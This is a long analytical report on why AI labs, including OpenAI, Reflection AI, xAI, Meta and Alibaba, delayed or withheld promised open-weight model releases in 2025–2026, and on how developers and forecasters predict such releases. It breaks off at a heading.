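The "quite amazing" result of June is even harder to check. OpenAI has not said which feature of gpt-oss it was, and there are no scores from before and after. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored above o3-mini and close to the newer o4-mini, somewhat better than the press had expected in July. A late improvement could explain the difference, but the reporter's source may also have been cautious. The discovery probably did not concern the model's architecture. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) cites Dylan Patel of the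 research firm SemiAnalysis, who observed before the release that OpenAI had used only publicly known components. The discovery may have been a better training method, but OpenAI did not disclose the details of its methods.

Goldman also reports the best evidence for weak results. OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and told reporters that others could run those tests and "make up their own minds". OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), states that the models beat open models of similar size at reasoning, but the benchmark charts in the model card include only OpenAI's own models. Lack of time does not convincingly explain the omission, because OpenAI did test other companies' open models on biology to find out whether gpt-oss would add to the danger. The missing comparison suggests that OpenAI did not expect a clear win. It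 does not show that poor scores delayed the release, and three weeks would have been little time to improve them.

Kimi K2 could have influenced OpenAI's decision to delay in July, but not the one in June, a month before K2 was released. If OpenAI was worried about K2, it gained little by waiting, because the model it released in August was about a ninth of K2's size.

Concern about API revenue explains the release date better than it explains the delays. OpenAI sold access to o4-mini, and gpt-oss let anyone download a model nearly as good. Interconnects' *gpt-oss* described this as OpenAI undercutting its own offerings. The release threatened revenue less because OpenAI was about to start selling a better model. Siegler wrote *OpenAI Figures Out Their Path Back to "Open"* on what looked like the eve of GPT-5's launch. A company protecting its revenue might well choose that week. However,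 OpenAI had earlier planned to release gpt-oss in June and then in mid-July, so it was probably not waiting for GPT-5, unless it expected GPT-5 sooner.

Safety testing is the best supported of these explanations for the July delay. The only evidence of the reason for the June delay is Altman's own statement.

### Reflection AI and Beam

Former Google DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection AI in March 2024 to build AI systems that write software. In October 2025 the company announced that it had raised $2 billion and had a larger aim. In *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, it promises to keep "building and releasing frontier models" but does not name a model, date or licence. The company wrote that it had built the tools for training and was "now scaling up". According to FutureSearch, the first model was due in early 2026.

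#### What investors and customers were promised

The investors of October 2025 were the first to back Reflection as a maker of open models. When the venture capital firm Lightspeed announced its investment in March 2025, it wrote about automated coding and did not mention openness (Turing Post, 2026). Laskin told reporters in October that Reflection would publish weights but keep most of its data and training pipeline private, so nobody had grounds to expect open-source AI in the strict sense. The investors' contracts are private and may contain dates that the public statements lack.

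By early 2026 the schedule had changed. *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026) reports that in January Antonoglou told an audience in Davos that Reflection planned to release its model later that year and hoped it would be "the most powerful open-weight model in the world". In March Turing Post found no public models on the company's Hugging Face page, and found that nobody could join the waiting list for its coding assistant, Asimov. When asked when something would appear, Antonoglou answered, "You will need to wait for it." The reason given was that building the model was hard and took everyone's attention.

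Despite the delay, Reflection had reportedly raised another $2.5 billion by April, at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money, about three times its October valuation. Investors may have known more about the model than the public did, or cared more about the team and the prospect of an American competitor to DeepSeek than about the release date.

Customers, too, signed up before there was a model. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection agreed in May 2026 to supply its models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War. FutureSearch describes all of Reflection's government and partnership deals as memoranda without a price. Customers with such agreements have been promised little and lose little if the model comes late.

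#### The compute

Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* reports that Reflection signed a deal in June for immediate access to SpaceX's Nvidia GB300 chips at the Colossus 2 data center. Under the deal, Reflection pays $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion over the full term, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Axios added that Reflection was "still training its models". In July the company rented another $1 billion of capacity from the cloud provider Nebius.

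Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October. It had trained the model's general abilities in under four weeks on 6,144 GB300 chips, then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 of them, according to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). The contract came 15 weeks before the announcement and the training took eight, which leaves seven weeks for setup and testing. The accounts of Beam's training do not place it at Colossus 2, but the dates and the matching chip type are consistent with training there.

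The contract mattered so much because the run was large. Eight weeks on those chips is about 11 million chip-hours, which would have taken Reflection about 15 months on 1,000 chips.

A lack of compute therefore explains the months before June well, but it does not excuse the original date. In October 2025 Reflection had not announced a contract close to this size, and with $2 billion it could hardly have committed to spending $6.3 billion. There was already reason to doubt that it would have the chips to train a leading model by early 2026. Reflection may also have been unready. Antonoglou's answers in March suggest that the team was still working out how to use its chips, in which case more of them would not have helped.

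#### The release

On 5 October Reflection promised to release Beam's weights later that month. The model was still in final red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and selected users could try an early version. Reflection published the weights on 16 October under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Safety testing can explain the eleven days between the promise and the release, but not the roughly nine months that had passed since early 2026.

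The package was more complete than most. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists several compressed versions, fine-tuning templates, and ready-made configurations for common model-serving programs. The package also included tools for measuring how fine-tuning affects the model's safeguards. The technical report followed in November, according to FutureSearch.

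Beam met the "later this year" date Reflection had promised, but it is not the most powerful open-weight model in the world, and Reflection did not claim it was. Reflection's own table gives Beam 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.3 for Kimi K3. Reflection mainly compared Beam with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, but Forlini notes that Z.ai had already released its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. FutureSearch places Beam well short of the top of the Artificial Analysis index, though its figures differ. It reports a score of 18, eleventh of the twelve open-weight models listed, but elsewhere puts Beam sixteen points behind a leader on 46, which would mean 30. The figures may come from different versions of the index.

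Reflection argues that Beam should be judged by cost. Marshall (2026) explains in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the company trained Beam to finish tasks with fewer tokens by penalizing unnecessary ones. Early indications from Artificial Analysis suggest that this worked, but Reflection's chart of scores against tokens leaves out DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known for efficiency.

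Reflection may have held back earlier, weaker versions, though probably not out of embarrassment, since it published a model that trailed K3 in its own table. FutureSearch cites a report in The Information that Reflection planned a first model in 2026 and a bigger one in early 2027. If that report is right, the hope Antonoglou expressed in Davos may have been about the bigger model, which is still unpublished.

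The remaining explanations, protecting revenue and timing releases around rivals, fit this case poorly. Reflection's API was free during its public beta, so there was no revenue to protect. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model, one day before Beam came out. A lab planning around rivals would have tried to release before Meta, or at least not the day after.

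### When several reasons hold at once

The reason a lab gives for a delay may be true but only the last in a chain of causes. Suppose a rival publishes a stronger model a week before a planned release, and the lab decides to train for another ten days. This produces a new checkpoint that needs new safety tests, so the lab announces a delay for safety testing. The announcement is accurate, but sceptics who blame the rival's release are also right. A shortage of compute can add to the delay, because a lab without spare chips can't run the training and the tests at the same time.

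It is therefore often more useful to ask what the lab would have done without each reason than to look for the single real one. Some kinds of evidence help show what it would have done.

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. The dates alone rule out Kimi K2 as a cause of OpenAI's June delay. The exemption from government review came in August 2026, long after Reflection had missed its first target, and Beam followed only after the training run was finished. So even if Reflection had worried about a review, the exemption was not enough to produce a model.

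The length of a delay also helps identify the likely reason for it. Extra tests or a further round of training take roughly a few weeks. If a delay lasts most of a year, the lab more likely lacked a finished model or the means to train one, even if it runs tests at the end.

The most useful fact for judging a lab's reason for a delay is whether the model changed during it. Readers could check this if the lab published a hash of the checkpoint it had planned to release. A match with the eventual download would rule out further training, leaving testing, legal work or a tactical wait as possible reasons. If the hashes differed, the lab could not have spent the delay only on tests and paperwork. It could then publish capability scores and safety results for both versions to show which had changed. Neither OpenAI nor Reflection did this, though it would have taken very little effort.

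Some statements deserve more trust because they don't benefit the speaker. Antonoglou's admission that the model was proving difficult was awkward for a company seeking money, and later events supported it. Altman's "quite amazing" deserves less trust because it promoted OpenAI. The "safety tests" explanation falls in between, since it makes a company look responsible but also invites people to ask for the results. OpenAI published results, and to settle the July question it would only need to add the dates on which it received METR's recommendations and ran the tests on gpt-oss-120b.

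## Weights that never appeared and openness policies that changed

OpenAI and Reflection AI released their weights late, but other labs have shown a model to the public and never released the weights, usually without announcing that they had dropped the plan.

An early case is the 34-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. In July 2023 Meta released versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), also gives test results for the 34-billion model, which Meta was "delaying" because it had lacked the time to red-team it sufficiently. The explanation is credible, since the 34-billion chat model gave unsafe answers more often than the other sizes in the paper's own human tests. About five weeks later Meta released Code Llama, a set of programming models, one of which it made by training the 34-billion model further on code. But it never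 released the general-purpose version or said whether it had finished red-teaming it. The lack of a 34-billion model mattered most to hobbyists, because a compressed model of that size just fits on one good consumer graphics card.

### How a promise lapses

Meta had set no release date for the 34-billion-parameter model, so it had no deadline to miss. When a lab does set a date, the promise most often lapses because the date passes and the lab says nothing. The lab hasn't withdrawn its last statement, so if asked, it can say it still plans to publish. The clearest example is xAI's Grok 3.

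A newer model can also make the promised one obsolete. The engineers who would prepare the release are busy with the successor, and fewer people want the old model each month. This is a weak excuse if the lab promised a model that was already old, as Musk did. Obsolescence also makes the promise easier to keep, because a lab loses few customers by giving away a model it has already replaced. Old weights remain useful to researchers who want to repeat an experiment or compare model generations.

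Sometimes a lab publishes a different model instead of the one it promised. Code Llama was a fair substitute for programming help but a poor one for general chat. More often the substitute is a smaller model from the same family, which fulfils a promise of "an open model" unless the lab named the model it would release.

A lab breaks a promise only if it commits to publishing a particular model's weights and then fails to do so. A change in its openness policy, meaning its general stance on publishing weights, is not in itself a broken promise, though people tend to call it one. Suppose a company publishes the weights of every model for three years and then sells the next model only through an API. Users who built products expecting free successors may have good reason to be angry, but the company has broken a promise only if it said the next model would be open too.

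A new policy does not cancel promises a lab made under the old one. If the lab had already promised to release a specific model, it still owes people the weights, or at least a statement that it won't release them.

### Grok 3

xAI had a decent record when Musk promised Grok 3. On 11 March 2024 Musk announced that the company would open-source Grok that week, and it published Grok-1 on the 17th, the week's last day. In early August 2025 Musk promised Grok 2 for the following week. The weights of Grok 2.5 arrived on 23 August, about a week late.

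Between Grok-1 and Grok 2.5, xAI changed the kind of model it published and tightened the licence. Grok-1 was a base model that the company had not fine-tuned for any task, according to Geek News Central's *Elon Musk Says xAI Has Open Sourced Grok 2.5* (2025). The European Open Source AI Index lists only the finished model for Grok 2.5. xAI released Grok-1 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and Grok 2.5 under its own Community License. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* explains that this licence makes the model free for research and non-commercial projects and ties commercial use to xAI's guidelines. The licence also forbids using the model to develop or train other large AI models and requires anyone who passes the model on to credit xAI.

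Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* calls Grok 2.5's licence non-commercial, which overstates the restriction if businesses may use the model under the guidelines. Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer quoted by Deccan Chronicle, called the licence "custom with some anti-competitive terms". So even an on-time release of Grok 3 might have disappointed people who expected terms like Grok-1's.

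Still, Musk promised unconditionally that Grok 3 "will be made open source". The deadline also matched xAI's recent practice. The company launched Grok 2 in August 2024 and published its weights a year later. It launched Grok 3 in February 2025, so releasing the weights in February 2026 would have followed the same one-year interval.

In February 2026, the month the weights were due, Musk confirmed the plan with the word "Yes" but gave no new date. xAI's silence therefore cannot be excused by a quiet change of policy before the deadline. xAI had published nothing by late July, five months after the deadline. The Daily News article on Reddit users' complaints, published about a year after the promise, is the latest firm evidence that the weights were still missing.

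Musk answered "Yes" without explaining the delay, and most of the reasons that labs usually give do not fit. xAI had sold Grok 3 through its API since April 2025, so unfinished training or a shortage of chips is an unlikely cause. Embarrassment over the chatbot's behaviour also seems unlikely, because xAI published Grok 2.5 soon after an episode in which, according to Geek News Central, Grok gave antisemitic answers and called itself "MechaHitler".

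Two other explanations are more plausible, though there is no direct evidence for either. If xAI built later models on the same base as Grok 3, competitors could learn something from the weights about products that xAI still sells. Releasing Grok 3 would then harm xAI more than releasing Grok 2.5, even though both models were old by the time they were due. Alternatively, xAI may not have got round to the release. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, just as the deadline arrived, and a release that brings in no money is easy to put off during a merger. However, Musk runs both companies, so he could still have ordered the release after the takeover.

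xAI missed its promised deadline for publishing Grok 3's weights, which passed in the spring of 2026 even with a few weeks' leeway. It could still publish them, and Grok 3 would then count as a late release.

### Meta's Llama and Muse models

#### Llama 4 Behemoth

On 5 April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third called Behemoth. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters and beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Meta's only statement about the weights was "we're not yet releasing Llama 4 Behemoth as it is still training".

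Meta did not write that it would publish Behemoth, and it gave no date. But a reader could reasonably take its statement as a promise, because "not yet" suggests a later release and the reason Meta gave would soon no longer apply. In the same post, Meta also called it important that "the leading models and systems are openly available".

By then, Meta had already used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick, which learned from the larger model's outputs as well as from ordinary text. This technique, called distillation, gives a lab much of the benefit of a huge model even if no one outside the lab ever runs it. The post also says that to fine-tune Behemoth, the team had to overhaul its whole procedure and discard 95% of its training examples, compared with about half for Maverick. Meta presented this as an achievement, but it is also a hint of trouble.

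Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relays a Wall Street Journal report from May that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially, and that Meta had moved the launch first to June and then to "fall or later". These were internal targets. Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so outsiders could not calculate a delay from the company's own statements.

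Meta had finished training Behemoth by July, according to a New York Times report summarized in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. The company had held the model back because of disappointing internal results, and reportedly stopped testing it when it set up its new Superintelligence Lab. According to the same report, quoted by Siegler, a small group that included Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, had then discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. A Meta spokesperson said that the company's position on open source was "unchanged" but did not comment on Behemoth. Meta's only official reason for withholding the weights had been that training was not finished, and it did not offer another once training ended.

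In April 2026 The Next Web (2026) still described Behemoth as repeatedly postponed. *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes, states that Meta aborted the model before release because it performed poorly. Two newspapers independently reported weak results, which is fairly good evidence, but all of it comes from unnamed sources. There is no comparable evidence that Meta held Behemoth back for safety.

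Behemoth was also quickly becoming outdated. Meta had advertised it as the best model that answers without step-by-step reasoning, just as the industry was moving to models that reason. Within months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had replaced the three models Behemoth had beaten. Meta might still have published it so that researchers could study how a teacher model of that size shaped its student models, but launching a flagship that trailed its rivals would have been awkward. By the strict test, Meta let an implied promise lapse rather than breaking an explicit one.

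#### From Llama to closed models

Behemoth disappeared while Meta was changing its general policy on openness. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued in an essay titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that developers need models that no vendor can alter or take away. He added that Meta could afford to provide them because its business was not selling access to models. That year he also predicted that the Llama models would become the "most advanced in the industry", according to Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025).

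Even then, Zuckerberg reserved the right to withhold models, saying on a podcast that summer, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do" (reprinted by BusinessGhana). Meta would not release a model if its capabilities changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. A year later, on 30 July 2025, he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as reported in Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025). This mostly repeated his earlier reservation with more emphasis, though many readers took it as a reversal.

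The bigger change was in how Meta planned to make money. According to Newsio, Zuckerberg devoted a whole section of the January 2025 earnings call to Llama but mentioned the name only once in October. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported in December that Meta's next model, codenamed Avocado, might be closed so that the company could sell access to it. This undercut the commercial half of the 2024 argument, because a company that sells access to its models gives up revenue when it publishes them.

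Zuckerberg attributed the new caution to the risks of superintelligence, while Bloomberg's sources described a search for paying customers. Both explanations could be true, and they are hard to tell apart from outside because concern about either misuse or revenue would lead a lab to offer the model through an API and withhold the weights.

Meta then released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Lab, on 8 April 2026 without weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls it the first Meta model released this way. That is true of the company's big public launches, but Meta had kept other models private before, including the more advanced ones that powered its own assistant. Fortune (2026) notes that Muse Spark was at first even less accessible than rivals' closed models, because only selected partners could use the API.

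Meta said at the launch that it hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg was more definite, writing on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Neither specified a model or a date. Developers who had relied on Llama did not get the successor they expected, but Meta had not promised to release Muse Spark's weights.

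#### Muse Spark Open

Four months later, on 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models distilled from Muse Spark, and announced that it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, describes Muse Spark 1.2 as the company's most advanced model on the market at the time.

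Outlets worded the promise differently. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to open the model "in the next few weeks". eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that Meta would open "a version of" Muse Spark in the coming weeks, which would also cover an altered checkpoint.

Meta published the weights on 15 October under a new name, Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the promised model. The wait was 66 days, or a little over nine weeks. Most people would not call that "a few" weeks, so the release was probably late, but the phrase is too vague to tell by how much.

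Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) does not mention the August promise or explain the delay, but it describes work that could have caused it. Meta gave the model "additional safety post-training" because open weights raise their own concerns, tested it under its internal safety framework, and reported that it met the thresholds for release. Meta also prepared the software unusually well. On the first day, seven hosting companies offered the model, seven common programs could run it, and Meta had tuned it for a pair of Apple desktop computers. Any of these jobs could take weeks, but Meta gives no dates, so outsiders cannot tell which of them held up the release or whether Meta started them only after making the promise.

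Because of the extra training, the downloadable model differs slightly from the one customers had been using. It may refuse more requests, and it may do slightly better or worse at ordinary work. A full evaluation report was to be "available soon", so people had to decide whether to use the model based on a shorter model card. The licence has limited commercial terms, whereas Glimmer was released under Apache 2.0.

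On 12 October, three days before releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Meta had promised Muse Spark 1.2 by name in August, so the release fulfilled that promise. But the August announcement was newsworthy partly because Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's best model at the time, and anyone who expected Meta to publish its best model got its second best. Meta very likely knew in August that a successor was on the way.

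Wang said Muse Wonder was staying closed because Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The security reason is easy to understand, although Wang did not name a test that Muse Wonder had failed. "Performance" is less clear. It could mean that Meta wants to keep its lead, or that it can run such a large model better than its users could. Kitson contrasts the decision with a recent podcast remark by Zuckerberg, who suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

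Kitson thinks European law provides another motive for publishing, because it exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. But the exemption is meant for truly open-source models and excludes those that pose a systemic risk. It therefore suits Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and a permissive licence, much better than Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and commercial limits.

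Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Without it and Reflection's Beam, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta had gone from publishing its leading models to publishing none of them, and had settled, at least for the moment, on publishing a strong model while withholding a stronger one.

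### Alibaba's Max models

Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, which developers around the world build on. For a long time its largest models, named Max, were an exception. It offered Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in 2026 only through its own services. "Preview" means only that the model is unfinished, though some people may have expected a download later because of it.

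Alibaba then promised the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and published them in August 2026. The release opened the top of the Qwen range and gave observers good reason at the time to think the company's policy had changed.

In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights, claiming that it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Alibaba may have gone back to selling its largest models, with Qwen3.8-Max as a single exception, or it may still release the weights. Three weeks had passed by early December, and Mistral took 23 days to publish Large 4 after its launch, so the missing weights are only weak evidence so far that Alibaba has changed its policy. Unlike Alibaba, however, Mistral had announced a deadline at the start.

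If Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed, it will have changed its policy twice within a few months without necessarily breaking a promise, because its commitment covered only Qwen3.8-Max. Commercial reasons could favor either choice. Free weights can bring customers to Alibaba's large cloud business, where they rent computers to run the model, but a model that competes with the best American ones might earn more if only Alibaba sells it. Both considerations already applied in August, so on their own they do not explain why the company would treat the two models differently.

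A company that built a product on Qwen3.8-Max can keep using it but can't count on an upgrade. To get the newer model's abilities, it may have to go back to an API.

### What one kept promise says about the next model

These three labs' models allow a rough comparison of two clues: whether the lab published its previous model and whether it has promised to publish the current one.

| Model | What the lab had said about the weights | What happened |
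|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | Promised within the week, March 2024 | Published that week |
| Grok 2.5 | Promised for the following week, August 2025 | Published about a week late |
| Grok 3 | Promised in about six months, August 2025 | Still missing about a year after the promise |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | "Not yet releasing", April 2025 | Never published |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Promised within weeks, August 2026 | Published after nine weeks, with extra safety training |
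| Muse Wonder | No promise; Meta wants to keep it closed | Not published |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | No known promise | Offered only as a service |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Promised in 2026 | Published in August 2026 |
| Qwen4-Max | No known promise | Launched without weights, November 2026 |

Of these nine models, the labs published the weights of four of the five they had explicitly promised and none of the other four. Explicit promises predicted publication much better than previous releases did. xAI had published two models before it failed to publish Grok 3, Meta published Scout and Maverick on the day it previewed Behemoth, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights about three months after opening Qwen3.8-Max.

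Nine models are a small sample, and they were chosen for the table because something notable happened to them. Muse Wonder and Qwen4-Max are also only weeks old. The pattern would not hold for every lab, since some routinely publish their best models without promising anything beforehand. It applies to companies that publish some models and sell others, leaving outsiders to guess which they will do with the next one.

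When a lab releases weights it promised, it shows that it can prepare a licence, a model card and working software, and that somebody there has the authority to approve a release. It doesn't show that the lab will want to do so again, because the drawbacks of a release change from one model to the next. A model that has just caught up with the leaders is worth more to its owner than one that trails them, and it may also be more dangerous if misused. A lab can therefore sincerely favour openness while its models trail and abandon it once they catch up.

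The kind of promise also matters. Before Grok 3, Musk had promised releases for the same week or the next, when the files were presumably ready or nearly so. That record was weak evidence about a promise for six months ahead, which depended on what xAI would be selling by then and who would be available to do the work. Similarly, Meta's release of Muse Spark 1.2 is good evidence about another model that Meta already sells and is about to surpass. For Muse Wonder, Wang's statement that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed is a better guide, and it suggests that the model's weights will stay private at least until Meta has a stronger one.

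## How developers forecast a promised release

A lab's record with earlier models is a poor guide to when it will release the next weights, so developers who need a date also look for other signs. Some put numbers on their guesses, so the guesses can be checked later.

### Signs that developers watch

Executives' posts are often the first sign of a release, and they tend to reveal what a lab is considering before it has decided when to act. In February 2025, more than a month before OpenAI promised an open-weight model, Altman suggested that the company might build one on the level of o3-mini, then its small reasoning model, or one for phones. In his poll on X, 53.9% of respondents chose the o3-mini-level model, according to Lin and Wu in *OpenAI delays open-weight model as Chinese rivals close in*. Developers could see from the poll which sizes OpenAI had in mind, but it gave no date and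 did not bind the company. OpenAI eventually released two sizes, and the larger one outperformed o3-mini.

Reading the original post helps developers avoid forecasting errors. Lin and Wu open their article by reporting that Altman had said in January that OpenAI would release the model the following week. Altman actually wrote the post in July, to postpone the launch. A developer who read only their opening sentence would have expected the weights within days.

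A preview is weak evidence that a model's weights will be released. In May 2026 there were unverified reports of a model labelled "Qwen3.7-Max-Preview" in Alibaba's chat service. Codersera's *Qwen 3.7* (2026) warned that this was not a downloadable model and that any release date in circulation was speculation, though it thought another release plausible because Qwen 3.6 had followed 3.5 so quickly. Alibaba did not publish the weights of any Max model until Qwen3.8-Max in August. Developers had better evidence for that release. On 3 August, when the model became available through an API, noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026) reported that the weights would follow the next week. Alibaba had released the weights by 13 August, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026).

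Codersera treats a repository with a model card on the lab's official Hugging Face page as the definitive sign that a model is out. This is nearly right, but Moonshot put up its page for Kimi K3 before the files were available to download, so it is worth checking for them too.

Developers can also watch the software that runs models. Much of the work on projects such as vLLM and llama.cpp is public, and a proposed change can reveal a model's structure and sometimes its name. When Meta released its small Muse Glimmer models in August 2026, Hugging Face (2026) had support ready the same day in several such programs, so engineers must have written it beforehand. But a lack of new code is only weak evidence that no release is coming, because engineers can keep their work private until the launch, and a model that reuses an old architecture may need very little new code.

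Rumours are the least reliable source, but they sometimes contain some truth. In June 2026 a joke about a nonexistent Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat" (roughly, "the fat kitten") spread across X and Reddit, with fake benchmark charts and, in some versions, claims of more than 30 trillion parameters and a speed of "1,000 meows per second". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined in, writing that it was "actually le gros chaton". *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the joke spread alongside a real expectation that Mistral was preparing a much larger model than before, and that by July the press was reporting on that expectation.

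Mistral launched Large 4 in October with one trillion parameters and the internal nickname "Le Chonk". Its chief scientist, Lample, told Franzen that one could see it as a first version of the idea. The people who expected a big model were right, but the joke's figures were about thirty times too high, and nobody could have used it to decide when to book hardware. Mensch's reply did not help either, since an executive can enjoy a joke whether or not it refers to a real model.

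### Promised models in the rankings

Some rankings count a model as open before anyone can download it. The venture capitalist Tunguz wrote on 20 July 2026 that Moonshot had "shipped" Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July. Moonshot had only announced the model that day, and it released the weights on 27 July. Tunguz also listed Meta's Muse Spark among recent open-source releases, although Meta had kept it closed.

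Mozilla handled promised releases more carefully in the September edition of its report on open-source AI. A chart in the report sorts the ten highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index into three categories: open weights, closed, and "Weights promised, not shipped". It shows the position on 1 September, and Mozilla published it on the 15th, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

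The model in the third category was very probably Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had promised its weights on 10 August and had not yet released them. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gives version 1.2 a score of 57, against 63 for Claude Opus 5, one of the leaders at the time. The other candidates fit badly, because Alibaba had already published Qwen3.8-Max and Grok 3 was far too old to be in the top ten.

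Meta kept its promise by publishing the weights on 15 October, 44 days after the date of the chart. But the score of 57 was for the version on Meta's API, which lacked the published version's extra safety training. Meta had also released a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September. It scored 61, and Meta would not say whether it would open that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). PyTorch describes the published model, Muse Spark Open, as sharing a base model with 1.3.

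A stricter method is to count a model only when its weights can be downloaded. Future AGI's *Open-Source AI News* (2026) uses this method and added Kimi K3 to its July list only when the full files were available. Artificial Analysis (2026) used the future tense to keep the distinction, writing on 23 October, twelve days before the weights came out, that Kimi K3.1 Pro "will lead open weights models".

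Strict counting also has a drawback, because the ranking can go out of date within hours. On 15 October, Artificial Analysis called Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the leading American open-weight model, and Meta claimed the same title for Muse Spark Open that day. Someone choosing a model to install now only needs to consider those already available to download, but Mozilla's third category is more useful to someone planning a product for next spring, provided they don't treat it as a slightly delayed version of the first.

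### FutureSearch's forecast for Reflection AI

In August 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated when Reflection AI would release the weights of its "flagship frontier open-weight language model". At the time, Reflection had not published any models.

| Chance that the weights are out | By |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15 October 2026 |
| 25% | 25 November 2026 |
| 50% | 25 January 2027 |
| 75% | 15 May 2027 |
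| 90% | 25 October 2027 |

Reflection's own guidance was "later this year". Interpolating between the dates in the table, FutureSearch gave that about a 40% chance of coming true.

There were several reasons to expect an early release. Reflection was spending heavily, had promised models to government customers, and finally had its chips. The White House had also ruled out a security review before release. But FutureSearch noted that Reflection had been saying "later this year" since February, and that the big SpaceX cluster had come online only in June. It reasoned that "nobody compresses a frontier pretraining run plus post-training into a quarter."

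Reflection trained Beam in about eight weeks and released the weights on 16 October, one day after the 10% date. FutureSearch's argument about training time therefore failed for Beam, though it may still hold for a model closer to the frontier.

#### Whether Beam was the flagship

The question was about a flagship, so a small early model would not have counted. FutureSearch had forecast later dates partly because of this, as Reflection reportedly planned a larger model for early 2027.

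FutureSearch counts Beam as the flagship, which makes its own forecast look much too late. The choice is reasonable, since Beam has 501 billion parameters and is the best model Reflection has released. But neither Reflection nor the question clearly defined "flagship", and the word could also mean the larger model still to come. In that case the question is still open, and a release in early 2027 would be close to the forecast's median of 25 January.

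#### What one result can tell us

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. FutureSearch's 10% and 90% dates bound an 80% interval, and Beam arrived just inside it. Beam would have fallen just outside if Reflection had published it two days earlier, but a single release is weak evidence of a forecaster's calibration either way.

Suppose a good forecaster's 80% intervals contain the answer 80% of the time, and an overconfident forecaster's contain it only 60% of the time. A single hit favours the good forecaster by only four to three. Even twenty questions leave some doubt, because the good forecaster would average 16 hits, but the overconfident one would get 14 or more about a quarter of the time.

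Counting hits also favors wide intervals, since a ten-year interval would almost never miss. FutureSearch's interval was about a year wide, which honestly reflected the uncertainty but was little help to someone deciding whether to rent machines in November. A fairer test would compare its forecasts with other people's on the same questions, across many labs. It would also have to use current forecasts. On 5 October Reflection promised Beam's weights for later that month, so the August estimate no longer reflected the best evidence available.

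### A market price for gpt-oss

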